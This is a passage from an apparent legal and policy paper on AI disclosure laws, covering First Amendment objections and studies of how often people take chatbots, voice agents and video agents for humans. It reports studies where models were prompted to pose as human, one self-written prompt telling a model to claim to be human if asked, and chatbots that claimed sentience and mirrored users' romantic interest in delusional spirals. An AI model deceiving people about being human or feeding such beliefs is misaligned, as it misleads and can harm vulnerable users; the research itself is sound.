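In the United States, the main legal objection to universal disclosure comes from the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. California's 2018 bot bill, as first drafted, would have required nearly every online bot to identify itself. EFF (2018) opposed it and gave examples of harmless bots it would cover, including one that posts poetry and one that lures argumentative people into arguing with it. Some of these projects would fail if labeled, because they only work when the audience is unsure who is speaking. EFF also argued that enforcement might unmask the anonymous people behind the bots.

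EFF thought a label might make sense for Google's phone assistant, and it accepted that a targeted rule could be justified for bots deployed at scale to sway voters. But it denied that mistaking a bot for a human is, on its own, a harm that can justify compelling speech, and argued that the state has to explain why it matters that a bot is speaking. In the election example, the harm is that somebody is manufacturing a false consensus. The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it, and EFF called the result a "crucial victory", though the narrowing left the law with a demanding test of intent.

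The argument resumed in 2025 over AB 410, when EFF wrote in a letter that an across-the-board disclosure requirement serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment. The Assembly committee called both points debatable and distinguished between bots by how they work. A programmer who writes a bot's rules by hand determines what it can say, so its output is an extension of the programmer's own speech. In machine learning, developers choose the data and the training goal, and the system works out its own rules, sometimes with results nobody intended. The committee concluded that such output has a weaker connection to any human's right to speak.

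The committee had some support for this argument. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media companies moderate posts, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as an algorithm makes more of the choices itself. The committee also quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein, who wrote that restricting the speech of Frankenstein's monster probably does not violate Dr. Frankenstein's rights. On the other side, EFF pointed out that people also code the more sophisticated chatbots. Eugene Volokh and his co-authors, whom the committee cites, accept that AI programs have no self to express but add that a person who carefully shapes a model to reflect her own views may be speaking through it.

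If the committee is right, the First Amendment gives a legislature more room to regulate generative systems than scripted ones. That favours a capability trigger over an origin trigger, and the argument does not depend on how many people each kind of bot fools. The committee's amended text still covered scripted bots. By July, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), the definition covered only bots whose posts were substantially all the output of generative AI, and it kept the reasonable-person test. Microsoft supported that version.

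The committee's reply is incomplete, however, because the law forces the operator to give the notice, and operators have speech rights even if nobody authors a chatbot's answers. The committee's better argument is that courts examine disclosure requirements less strictly than other speech rules, and routinely uphold them, because they burden speakers less than a restriction would. AB 410 also didn't limit what a bot could discuss. This argument seems persuasive for a shop's support chatbot but much weaker for an artist whose work depends on people being unsure whether they are talking to a bot, though the reasonable-person test would not exempt the artist. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that the bill stalled in committee in August 2025, so no court has ruled on it.

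### Where the definitions fail

A trigger based on generative AI misses simple systems that mislead people, such as JDI Dating's Virtual Cupids. ELIZA also followed a script, yet Walsh recounts that its creator's secretary asked to be left alone with it. Defenders of the trigger can correctly answer that ordinary deception law still covers the dating site, but relying on that law adds a perception test to the capability trigger, so the operator of a scripted bot must again predict what people will believe.

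Definitions also go out of date. California's 2018 law covers an "automated online account", which suits a Twitter bot much better than a voice agent that phones a dentist. Seven years later, AB 410 added "or application" but still covered only bots that communicate online. AB 410 and the New York State Senate's text both define generative AI as emulating the characteristics of its training data. That definition is fairly accurate for a model trained to imitate text, but it may be less accurate for one that learns mostly by trial and error. Legislatures can reduce the problem by letting an agency update the definition. Utah, for example, lets its consumer protection division extend the state's high-risk category by rule.

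Broad definitions remain applicable for longer as technology changes, but they cover products that nobody mistakes for a person. Whether that matters depends on what the law requires. A single line in the terms of service costs a maker of professional software almost nothing, but it is unlikely to inform anyone. A spoken notice at the start of every call, or a reminder every three hours, is a real burden on products where it serves no purpose. People may also learn to ignore notices that appear everywhere, including the few that would have been informative.

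Walsh expected his proposal to be temporary. He wrote that society might repeal it once AI systems become the norm, and that if autonomous cars turn out to be the better drivers, it may make more sense to mark the cars that humans drive. That is reasonable if the purpose of disclosure is to warn people about something unfamiliar. It is harder to accept for a receptionist or a voter, who may want to know whether they are talking to a person however common AI systems become.

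### The six cases under both triggers

The AI agent's call to the dentist is the best case for both triggers. The agent runs on generative AI and nobody is choosing its words, so it must identify itself, whether or not the receptionist counts as a consumer or would have been fooled. AB 410 put the duty on the person who uses the bot, so the patient could have faced a $1,000 penalty for omitting a disclosure that only the developer could reliably build in. Putting the duty on the developer would better fit the argument from advance compliance.

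A generative AI trigger does not cover Anna or the keyword bot, though either may fool some customers. An origin trigger covers both. But these bots' replies have the strongest claim to be their authors' own speech, so covering them carries the greatest legal risk in the United States. For Anna the benefit is also small, since few customers would act differently if they knew it was a bot.

Under either trigger, the code assistant must carry a notice that its users do not need. The burden is small under South Korea's rule. New York's schedule of reminders would irritate a developer who works with the assistant all day, which is a good reason to limit such schedules to AI companions.

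A function trigger is designed for cases like the labelled companion. If a user in New York talks to it for four hours one evening, she will see a notice at the start and another three hours in, and she will already know the information in both. The trigger correctly covers a system that might harm her, but that does not show that this notice is the right response. The crisis protocol that the same laws require may well matter more to her.

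The two triggers lead to different results for an AI-drafted email. No origin duty applies, since an employee read the draft and chose to send it. A clause covering all generative replies would require her to disclose that AI drafted it. Such a clause would also require disclosure to the recipient of a machine-written condolence letter, which a perception clause would not. But it would cover every message in which software had rewritten a sentence. Legislators have mostly avoided such broad coverage by exempting reviewed text. The Assembly committee modelled AB 410's exemption for human oversight on a 2024 California law about AI-generated messages to patients, which need no disclaimer if a licensed or certified health care provider has read or reviewed them.

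## How often people take a machine for a person

A disclosure rule based on capability would be a good substitute for one based on perception if the most capable systems were also the ones people mistake for humans. If capability predicts these mistakes badly, the rule will cover products that nobody mistakes for a person and miss some that many people do.

### The three-party Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with two unseen partners, a person and a machine. Both try to convince the judge that they are the person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. In some recent versions, the judge talks to a single partner and decides whether it is human. The three-party version is probably harder for the machine because the judge can compare it directly with a real person.

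For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the test with two groups, 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone played four rounds as judge and four as the human partner. Rounds lasted up to five minutes, and the researchers analysed 1,023 of them.

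The language models received one of two prompts. The minimal prompt stated that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and included background such as recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA had only its script. The table gives the share of rounds in which the judge picked the machine, rather than the person, as the human, so guessing would produce 50%.

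| System | Instructions | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Script | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human far more often than not when it had a persona prompt. Without that prompt, most judges correctly picked the human. The persona prompt raised the rate at which judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human by 37 percentage points, and raised LLaMa's rate by 18. The two models' rates differed by 17 points with the prompt and by only 2 without it, so the instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o was explicitly instructed to pass as human but did no better than ELIZA.

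A disclosure rule triggered by generative AI fits these results poorly. It would cover GPT-4o and exempt ELIZA, although judges picked the two as human about equally often. It would also treat both versions of GPT-4.5 the same, although judges picked one as human twice as often as the other.

Supporters of the capability trigger can fairly reply that no instructions would have got ELIZA to 73%. A system's capability limits how human an operator can make it seem, and the instructions determine how close it gets to that limit. Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that prompting these models to be indistinguishable from humans is relatively easy. Since an operator can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, a legislature might reasonably regulate based on what the model could be made to do. This argument seems right for a general-purpose model that thousands of businesses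 will customise, but much weaker for the code assistant, whose maker has no reason to give it a human character.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 Prolific participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes. GPT-5, which replaced the withdrawn GPT-4.5, won 59% of its rounds in character, LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5 had with Prolific judges, but the rounds were three times as long, so the difference could be due to the model, the extra time or both.

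### What judges go by

Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute rounds and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they mostly cited their partner's writing style, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation went. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore its instructions, which a customer with a billing problem is unlikely to do.

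Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One did not think an AI would be so rude. If people increasingly expect machines to be polite and fluent, a crude script may start to look more human, contrary to the assumption behind a capability trigger.

Finnish judges also did worse at recognising a model than researchers had predicted. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected them to recognise ChatGPT 5.2 because models learn from much less Finnish than English and because spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Each of 36 judges put at least three questions to a person and to the model. In the final judgments, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, and the true share of correct answers could be anywhere from about a third to three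 fifths, but the result is hard to reconcile with reliable detection.

Judges often relied on colloquial language to identify humans. In 23 exchanges they took it as a sign of a human, and they were right in 2, undecided in 6 and wrong in 15. Questions about the known limits of language models worked better. The researchers had described the experiment to the model and asked it to write its own persona prompt. That prompt told the model to use small hesitations and incomplete sentences, and to say it was human if anyone asked. In San Diego, judges asked in 19% of rounds. Those rounds would have ended at once if the model had been required to answer truthfully.

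Knowing the person on the other side may help less than one would expect. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific judges, possibly because they could ask about campus life, but most still chose GPT-4.5 in character over a fellow student. For *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built a system that used ten years of private messages to imitate one of the researchers. Friends and colleagues picked the real researcher in 13 of 20 rounds, too few rounds to distinguish the result from guessing. People in groups seem to make the same mistake. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models chatted together and judged one another, and the people sometimes took models for humans.

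### Voices and faces

Results for speech depend heavily on the kind of voice. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Volunteers recorded short conversations with each system, often after giving it a role such as the volunteer's mother. Another 397 people made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was human. They judged the nine systems human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real speakers in English and 70% in Chinese.

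The systems followed the conversation and remembered what the speaker had said nearly as well as people do. Listeners noticed flaws in their delivery, such as regular rhythm, misplaced stress and the absence of "um" or audible breath. Two text-to-speech programs reading scripted dialogues seemed more human than most of the nine systems, although they could not hold a conversation. Utah's definition of generative AI would probably not cover a phone line that played such recordings.

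Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared generic ElevenLabs voices, created from settings for age, gender and accent, with ElevenLabs clones, each made from about four minutes of a real person's speech. British listeners heard both kinds mixed with recordings of real people, and judged 39% of the generic voices, 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices to be human. A company could therefore raise the chance that callers take its agent for a person by about 30 percentage points by switching from a generic voice to a clone, without changing what the agent can do.

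Listeners' judgments also depended on what else they heard. They took the same 40 human recordings for human 81% of the time when these were mixed with generic voices, but only 62% of the time when mixed with clones. This makes it risky to compare rates across studies. For example, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites one experiment in which listeners spotted deepfaked speech about 73% of the time and another in which they were right about 60% of the time. The gap could reflect better synthesis, a different mix of recordings, or both.

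People did much better with video. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) paired 200 people with AI agents on video calls. The participants did not know they would meet an AI, and the agents had instructions to present as human. Afterwards, 80.5% of participants reported that they had realised within 10 seconds, 3% needed more than five minutes, and 1% never realised. The most common giveaways were unnatural movement, tone of voice and facial expression. The agents also took almost four seconds on average to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second in conversations between people.

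The agents ran on several language models, including GPT-4o, and participants' ratings of realism barely differed by model. In an earlier one-to-one text test that Jones and Bergen cite, judges took GPT-4o with a persona prompt for a human 77% of the time. The two experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, but they suggest that the same model can be convincing in text and obviously artificial behind an animated face. Barrington and colleagues expect realism to improve quickly, so the video result may not last.

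None of these experiments changed only a name or a photograph, the features that matter for Anna, the shop's help window. The closest evidence comes from the persona prompt, which changed the character and the writing style together.

### Judges are not customers

Jones and Bergen's judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine and had to choose which was the human, so the 73% for GPT-4.5 is not the share of customers who would take it for a person. A judge who was guessing would pick the machine half the time without ever believing that it was human. Segersven and Henttonen allowed for this by counting the least confident verdicts as undecided, which they did for 42 of the 178 judgments on single exchanges.

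People looking for machines also mistake humans for them. Wellyanto and colleagues note that judges in an earlier two-party test recognised humans as human only 66% of the time. They also describe a game in which 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of those against a bot.

People who suspect most callers of being machines can seem good at detecting AI. In *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, 4,100 US adults each heard or read one scam call. Listeners identified the AI voices 70.3% of the time, but they recognised human callers as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, so they took more than half of the real people for machines. Someone who answered "AI" every time would have identified every AI voice correctly. In a much smaller study, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people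 classified scam recordings and did worse than chance, mistaking AI voices for human ones and human voices for AI.

The laboratory rates could be too high or too low for a given service, and the direction of the error probably varies between services. A customer thinking about her refund has no reason to look for a machine, so she may miss signs that a judge would catch. But most companies do not tell their bots to act like an introverted teenager, and many chat windows have a robot icon or a name like "virtual assistant". Jones and Bergen also expect that a language model with no prompt would fail their test for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI.

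The video study comes closest to testing people who are not on the lookout for an AI, because the researchers did not announce it. But the researchers asked participants how long they took to *realise* they were talking to an AI. The question gives away the answer, and people may not want to admit they were fooled. Participants in an online study may also expect something odd to happen.

### Evidence from ordinary use

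Field evidence is much thinner, and most of it does not give a rate of mistakes. The *RealityTest* survey recorded people's doubts rather than their mistakes. Complaints and lawsuits show that some people were fooled, but not how many weren't. In the JDI Dating case, some users who did not pay to answer a Virtual Cupid may have guessed that it was not a real person.

Gausen and colleagues point out that people on the telephone have only the voice to judge by. According to an account from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, a "real estate assistant" named Daniel cold-called a Brisbane radio host shortly before a broadcast, and she needed several minutes to realise that Daniel was not a person. This is a single case, which she told because it was surprising, so it is weak evidence of how often such calls succeed.

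*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* offers indirect evidence from an experiment on a Chinese truck-sharing platform, which randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers to calls from a voice chatbot offering them work. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot disclosed what it was. The disclosure should have made little difference if every driver had already known, so some of them had probably not realised. But the drop does not show how many, because a driver who suspected a machine might still be put off by hearing it confirmed. Interjections and filler words made drivers more likely to respond, but the experiment measured only what drivers did, so this effect could come from a more pleasant call as easily as from a false belief that the caller was human.

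At the other extreme, nearly all users of one unlabelled research chatbot knew that it was AI. This is consistent with the Brisbane call, because people who open a chatbot expect software, while people who answer the phone mostly still expect a person.

The gap is harder to fill for social media and dating apps, because researchers usually do not know which accounts are bots. Jones advises people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human. The advice is sensible given how the models perform in the test, but it is based on laboratory results rather than a measurement of how many strangers online are machines.

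### Older and less experienced users

A reasonable-person test covers vulnerable groups only if a business targets them, so it matters whether some groups are much easier to fool. The evidence is mixed. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of age, knowledge about language models, or how often judges used chatbots, and there was none in the 15-minute test either. In the scam-call study, people who used AI often were no better at spotting AI voices than people who never used it (51.2% against 54.4%). But Li and colleagues found that the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar, and that younger groups did better than older ones.

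One possible explanation is that experience helps only while machines have recognisable flaws. A practised listener could learn to hear the unnatural rhythm of the nine speech systems, but a language model in character may have no comparable flaw. The Finnish judges' trust in colloquial language suggests that experience may even mislead people, since 83% of those who registered for that experiment already used language models.

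These findings are not reassuring about the people legislators worry about most. The San Diego undergraduates had a mean age of about 21 and the Prolific participants about 40. Lavan and colleagues recruited nobody over 65. The video study included people up to 75, but all its participants had signed up for paid work online. An 85-year-old woman who answers a landline and has never used a chatbot is almost certainly missing from all these samples, so a finding that age does not matter between 20 and 60 is weak evidence about her.

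### A study that could settle the point

The missing study would measure what people believe in a real service before anyone mentions AI, and would vary the system and its presentation separately. Suppose a retailer randomly assigns customers who open its support chat to one of five groups. Two groups reach a language model and two reach a keyword script. In each pair, one group sees a plain "support" window and the other sees "Anna", who has a woman's photograph and a chatty manner. The fifth group reaches human staff, so that researchers can distinguish false belief from a general habit of answering "human".

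After the chat, the retailer asks customers to describe who or what helped them, in their own words. It then asks whether they thought it was a person or a machine, or could not tell, and how sure they were. The "could not tell" answer matters because "would believe" and "could believe" rules may treat those customers differently. Finally, the retailer asks what they would have done differently had they known. In the scam-call study, the caller's persuasiveness was the best predictor of compliance among the factors measured, whether or not people thought the caller was human, so a false belief may be common without affecting what people do.

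If 15% of customers took one version for a person and 10% took another, the retailer would need about 700 customers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A large retailer could easily reach that number. Repeating the study by phone and with older customers would be harder, though the answer matters most for the call to the dentist and the pensioners' helpline. Researchers would also need to withhold notices from some people, so they would need ethical approval, a debriefing and a place where the law does not already require the notice.

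If the language model fooled many more customers than the script did under both presentations, a capability trigger would be a reasonable proxy for mistaken identity and would provide certainty with few drawbacks. If the Anna persona fooled people whether a language model or a script was behind it, legislators concerned about false beliefs would do better to regulate the name, photograph and voice. If only the combination of a language model and a human persona fooled many people, which is roughly what the San Diego results suggest, a sensible rule would probably combine both criteria, as most of the state companion laws already do.

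## Attributing a mind to a known machine

A study of whether people mistake a machine for a human misses the customer who knows she is chatting to a machine but thinks it likes her. How much that matters depends on why people attribute minds to things they know are machines, and on what they do as a result. If greater capability makes the attribution stronger or more harmful, a disclosure rule based on capability addresses a risk that a rule based on user perception misses.

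### Triangles, ELIZA and polite computer users

People attribute minds to things much simpler than a chatbot. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film in which two triangles and a small circle moved around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They asked 34 of the students simply to write down what happened, and all but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who fought, hid and chased one another. PRISM's *Perceptions of Consciousness, Intelligence, and Trust in Large Language Models* (2025), an interview with the psychologist Clara Colombatto, traces the same habit from bouncing triangles to chatbots. The students knew they were watching shapes, so a label saying so would have given them no new information. But a story is the easiest way to describe such a film, so their accounts are weak evidence that anyone believed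 a triangle had feelings.

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that replied to users in written language. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each message for keywords and picked the one with the highest rank. Each keyword had templates for splitting a sentence into pieces, and each template had stock replies with gaps for those pieces.

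If a user typed "My neighbour ignores me," ELIZA found the keyword "my" and swapped the pronouns to get "your neighbour ignores you". It then used a template to extract everything after "your" and inserted that into a stock reply, "Why do you say your neighbour ignores you?" It also stored the phrase. If a later message contained no keyword, ELIZA could reply "Earlier you said your neighbour ignores you". If it had nothing stored, it printed something like "Please go on."

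ELIZA therefore seemed to listen and remember, although it had no information about neighbours. Weizenbaum chose the role of a therapist because it hid this lack of knowledge. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. The user supplied most of the intelligence in the conversation by assuming a similar purpose behind ELIZA's replies.

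*Manipulation and the AI Act* quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum says he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR. The secretary who wanted to be alone with the program had watched him work on it for months, so she knew what it was. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* notes that he later called such reactions "powerful delusional thinking". His evidence is anecdotal, and he did not count the users who had no such reaction. Still, ELIZA evidently did not have to be mistaken for a person to have this effect, since judges in the recent Turing tests picked it as the human in only 23% of rounds.

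In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues at Stanford University tested such reactions in experiments. Their theory, "computers are social actors", holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers without believing that a computer is a person. One experiment by Nass and colleagues concerned politeness. People tend to judge someone's work more kindly when that person asks for the judgment than when a third party does. A computer tutored the participants, tested them and then praised its own performance. The participants then rated how well it had done, some on the same computer, some on an identical computer and some on paper.

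Participants who answered on the same computer gave it better and more uniform ratings than the others did. The researchers ran the experiment once with text-based computers and once with computers that spoke, using 30 people each time. Participants insisted that they had not been polite to a machine. In a related study on teamwork, Nass and colleagues (1996) found that people who were told their results depended on a computer's work became more open to its influence. People could respond in these ways without thinking that a computer has feelings, since politeness can be a habit.

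The replication record since then is poor. In 2023 the psychologist Evelien Heyselaar repeated an early experiment by Nass's group and did not find the effect. Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, quote the conclusion that the theory "no longer applies to desktop computers". The entry *Are People Polite to Computers?* in FORRT's replication database lists one attempt to repeat the politeness result, a 2020 study with robots, and records it as a failure.

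The original effect may have been overestimated, since each group had only about ten people. *One size fits all?*, a study of how people treat robots, reports a different explanation from Heyselaar, that people respond socially only to new kinds of technology. The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* gives this some support. Adults aged 18 to 29 no longer showed the effect, but older adults did, particularly those aged 43 to 51. The preprint attributes the difference to familiarity, although the age groups differ in many other ways.

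Language models may be new and humanlike enough to bring the effect back. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts this because chatbots give richer social cues than a desktop computer could. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* comes closer to testing it by repeating a 2019 study with an updated chatbot. A human conversational style still made the bot seem more socially present, but the effects were generally smaller than before. If people get used to each generation of machines, no fixed level of capability will reliably produce a social response, and a capability definition could go out of date for the same reason as a perception test.

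People respond socially even to machines, but their response also depends on whether they believe they are dealing with a human. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please an interviewer they took for a human than one they took for a computer. This favours basing disclosure rules on user perception, because it suggests that mistaking a machine for a human adds to the social response the machine would get anyway.

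### How many people believe it

Survey results about language models vary widely, mostly because the questions differ. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024), about two thirds of 300 US residents thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT had experiences. The University of Waterloo's press release about the study, *Is AI conscious?*, announced that most people say yes. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) reports that more than 90% of respondents allowed some possibility that AI could be conscious, with 11 of 123 rating it completely unlikely.

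In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers for the probability that AI systems already had subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The public's mean was 16%, so a minority must have given high probabilities. About 17% of Americans surveyed in November 2026 thought that some current AI systems were sentient (Sentience Institute, *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare*, 2026).

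These results are compatible, because someone who gives ChatGPT a one-in-twenty chance of having experiences counts towards the two thirds but presumably not the 17%. Most people seem to think chatbots probably feel nothing, and perhaps one in six disagrees. Even those who attribute some sentience to AI usually attribute very little. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reviews studies in which people generally rated AI below ants.

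The Sentience Institute's figure has barely changed since 2021, when it was 18%. Chatbots improved greatly over those five years, so this is good evidence that greater capability does not by itself persuade the public that AI is sentient. The share who saw AI as having emotions did rise between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT and its rivals appeared, but by 2026 it had fallen back to its earlier level. People also reported feeling less socially connected to AI. The public seems to be getting used to a new technology. But the surveys ask about AI in general, and someone who tells a pollster that machines feel nothing may feel differently when talking to a companion chatbot that remembers her birthday.

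People who use chatbots more often seem more willing to attribute experiences to them. Colombatto and Fleming found this with ChatGPT, and the survey of 123 people found a similar pattern. Conversation may encourage the belief, or people inclined to it may enjoy chatbots more, but a survey taken once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Greater capability might still lead people to attribute minds to AI later. Dreksler and colleagues found that most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book, whereas most researchers did not think so for any of the tasks in the survey. As AI systems do more of this work, people who think it requires subjective experience will have to change their minds or conclude that the systems have such experience. The flat trend suggests that few have concluded this so far.

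### Which features raise the attribution

Participants in the *Identifying Features* survey also rated how conscious passages by Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic language model, seemed. Passages seemed more conscious when the model reflected on its own thinking or expressed its own emotions, and less conscious when they focused on knowledge, although knowledge is much closer to what most people mean by capability.

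An operator can lead people to attribute more mental capacities to a model without changing the model. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that people who watched a short video presenting language models as companions attributed more mental capacities to them than people who watched videos presenting them as machines or tools, or who watched no video. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 395 people, in which changing an agent's personality affected how socially present it seemed and whether people wanted to keep using it.

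Borges and Gill go further and argue that placement matters more than the model. Borges built an assistant called Liv on top of Claude and used it for two months in his own group chats. Liv had a name, a picture, a phone number and a sense of humour modelled on his. One friend was hurt when Liv did not react to a photograph of her baby. Borges knew what Liv was because he had built it, but he writes that he kept telling himself it was a tool although it didn't feel like one. Borges and Gill think that the same model behind a plain text box would not have had this effect.

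This is one builder's account, with twelve interviews and no comparison group. The claim that such features work independently of capability also seems too strong. Liv booked a table by telephone and corrected the hostess when she misheard the name, which ELIZA could not have done whatever it was called. But if Borges and Gill are even roughly right, a capability trigger based on generative AI treats the plain text box and Liv alike, although only Liv hurt anyone's feelings. A function trigger based on memory, persona and ongoing emotional conversation would distinguish them much better.

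An AI's direct claims to have feelings may matter less than expected. According to *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, people who read an AI's statement that it was sentient mostly thought it was pretending. That is reassuring about strangers reading a transcript, but it may not apply to someone who has talked to the same chatbot for months.

### Attachment to companions

A person can become attached to a chatbot without thinking it is conscious. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026) describes a study of users of the companion app Replika, who felt closer to their companion than to their closest human friends. Those who lost it grieved much as they would for a friend. Replika is marketed as an AI companion, so nearly all these users must have known it was software. However, they had chosen the app and kept using it, so the study is weak evidence of how many people would become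 attached if they tried one.

OpenAI's GPT-4o is a more awkward case, because the company offered it as a general assistant. Thousands of users mourned the model when OpenAI withdrew it, and Borges and Gill report that these users missed its personality rather than its abilities. Its replacement was more capable, so attachment did not follow capability here. A function trigger limited to systems designed to simulate a relationship would probably not have covered GPT-4o.

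Attachment and beliefs about consciousness can also reinforce each other. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of people whose chatbot use had gone badly wrong. Every participant expressed affection or romantic interest and wrote as though the chatbot were sentient. In all but one set of logs, the chatbot claimed to feel emotions or otherwise represented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it in the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience.

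The researchers chose these people because of what had happened to them, so the figures cannot show how common such spirals are. The multiples also don't prove that the chatbot's replies caused the beliefs. But they show a chatbot adapting to a user's affection and returning it, which a fixed script cannot do nearly as well. ELIZA could repeat a phrase from earlier in the conversation, but current systems can provide memory, a consistent personality and emotional responsiveness for months. Gausen and colleagues observe that people want all three from a companion.

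Capability probably affects how long an attachment lasts and how far it goes more than whether people attribute a mind at all. The evidence is indirect. A proper test would give people weak and strong models with the same name and personality and follow those people for several months, and no published study has done this.

People who attribute more of a mind to a machine are not always more influenced by it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked people what mental states a language model had and let them revise their decisions after seeing its advice. People who thought the model more intelligent took more of its advice. Those who thought it more conscious did not, and those who attributed more feelings and other experiences to it took slightly less. A user who believes that a chatbot has feelings may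 therefore be no easier to mislead about a mortgage. However, the experiment used factual decisions, and its participants had no relationship with the model to protect.

These answers favour different triggers. If the concern is any social response at all, only an origin trigger is broad enough, because even a script can produce such a response. But that trigger would require notices on nearly everything to address a reaction that is often trivial. If the concern is a long attachment that can go badly wrong, a function trigger fits best, since it depends on the features that sustain a relationship. The evidence gives little reason to think that people attribute minds only to generative AI, so a trigger based on generative AI suits neither concern well.

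### Harmless play

Most mind attribution is probably harmless. Dregger and colleagues cite a company survey of 8,000 robot vacuum owners, though the sample was not representative. More than half had named the machine, and 63% of those thought it had a personality. It is hard to see what a legislature should do about this.

Abusing a chatbot may be a kind of play. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, discuss a study in which users insulted and propositioned the chatbot Jabberwacky far more often than people do one another. The researchers concluded that the users knew their words were harmless, and that people treat talking computers as "something not quite an object and yet not quite human". Lima and Morisseau find little evidence that people go on to treat other people this way, and warn that chatbots which lecture their users may provoke resentment and make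 the behaviour worse. They note that nobody knows how common the abuse is, since companies don't publish their customers' conversations.

Some of this play is good for people. *When Nobody Around Is Real* cites research in which chatbots eased loneliness through companionship and encouragement. Gausen and colleagues consider consensual role-play a legitimate use and note that explicit reminders that the chatbot is an AI could disrupt it, which is one reason they prefer that it answer truthfully when asked. On this view, a notice is at best a nuisance to an adult who has knowingly chosen a fiction.

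The comparison with fiction is fair for most users, who can leave the story as a filmgoer does, but not for all. One participant in the delusional-spiral study told the chatbot, "I believe your still as self aware as I am as a human", and nothing in the sentence suggests role-play. A single message may not be enough for an operator to distinguish that user from an enthusiastic role-player. The objection therefore justifies leaving most users alone and is a good argument against frequent reminders on ordinary products, but it is a much weaker argument against duties that apply only when a conversation shows signs of trouble.

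The other half of the objection, that none of this is a disclosure law's business, is harder to answer. The user who wrote that sentence already knew he was talking to AI, so a notice would have to address his actual belief, for example by stating that the system has no feelings. Researchers and the public both think this is probably true of current systems, but a law requiring that statement would settle a question on which the experts surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues did not all agree.

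A legislature could also rewrite the perception trigger to require a notice when a reasonable person could believe that the system has feelings. That would at least address the right issue, but which systems it covered would depend heavily on the wording. Two thirds of people see some possibility that a current system is sentient, but only about one in six thinks that any of them is, so a "could believe" test might cover every chatbot and a "would believe" test almost none. The "would believe" test would also leave out the people in the chat logs, because a reasonable person would not believe what they came to believe.

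## What disclosure changes for the user

Researchers test what a notice does for users by telling some people that they are dealing with a machine, telling others nothing or something false, and comparing the groups. The effects range from none to a steep drop in sales. Much of this variation seems to come from what people would have believed without the notice.

### Users who already know

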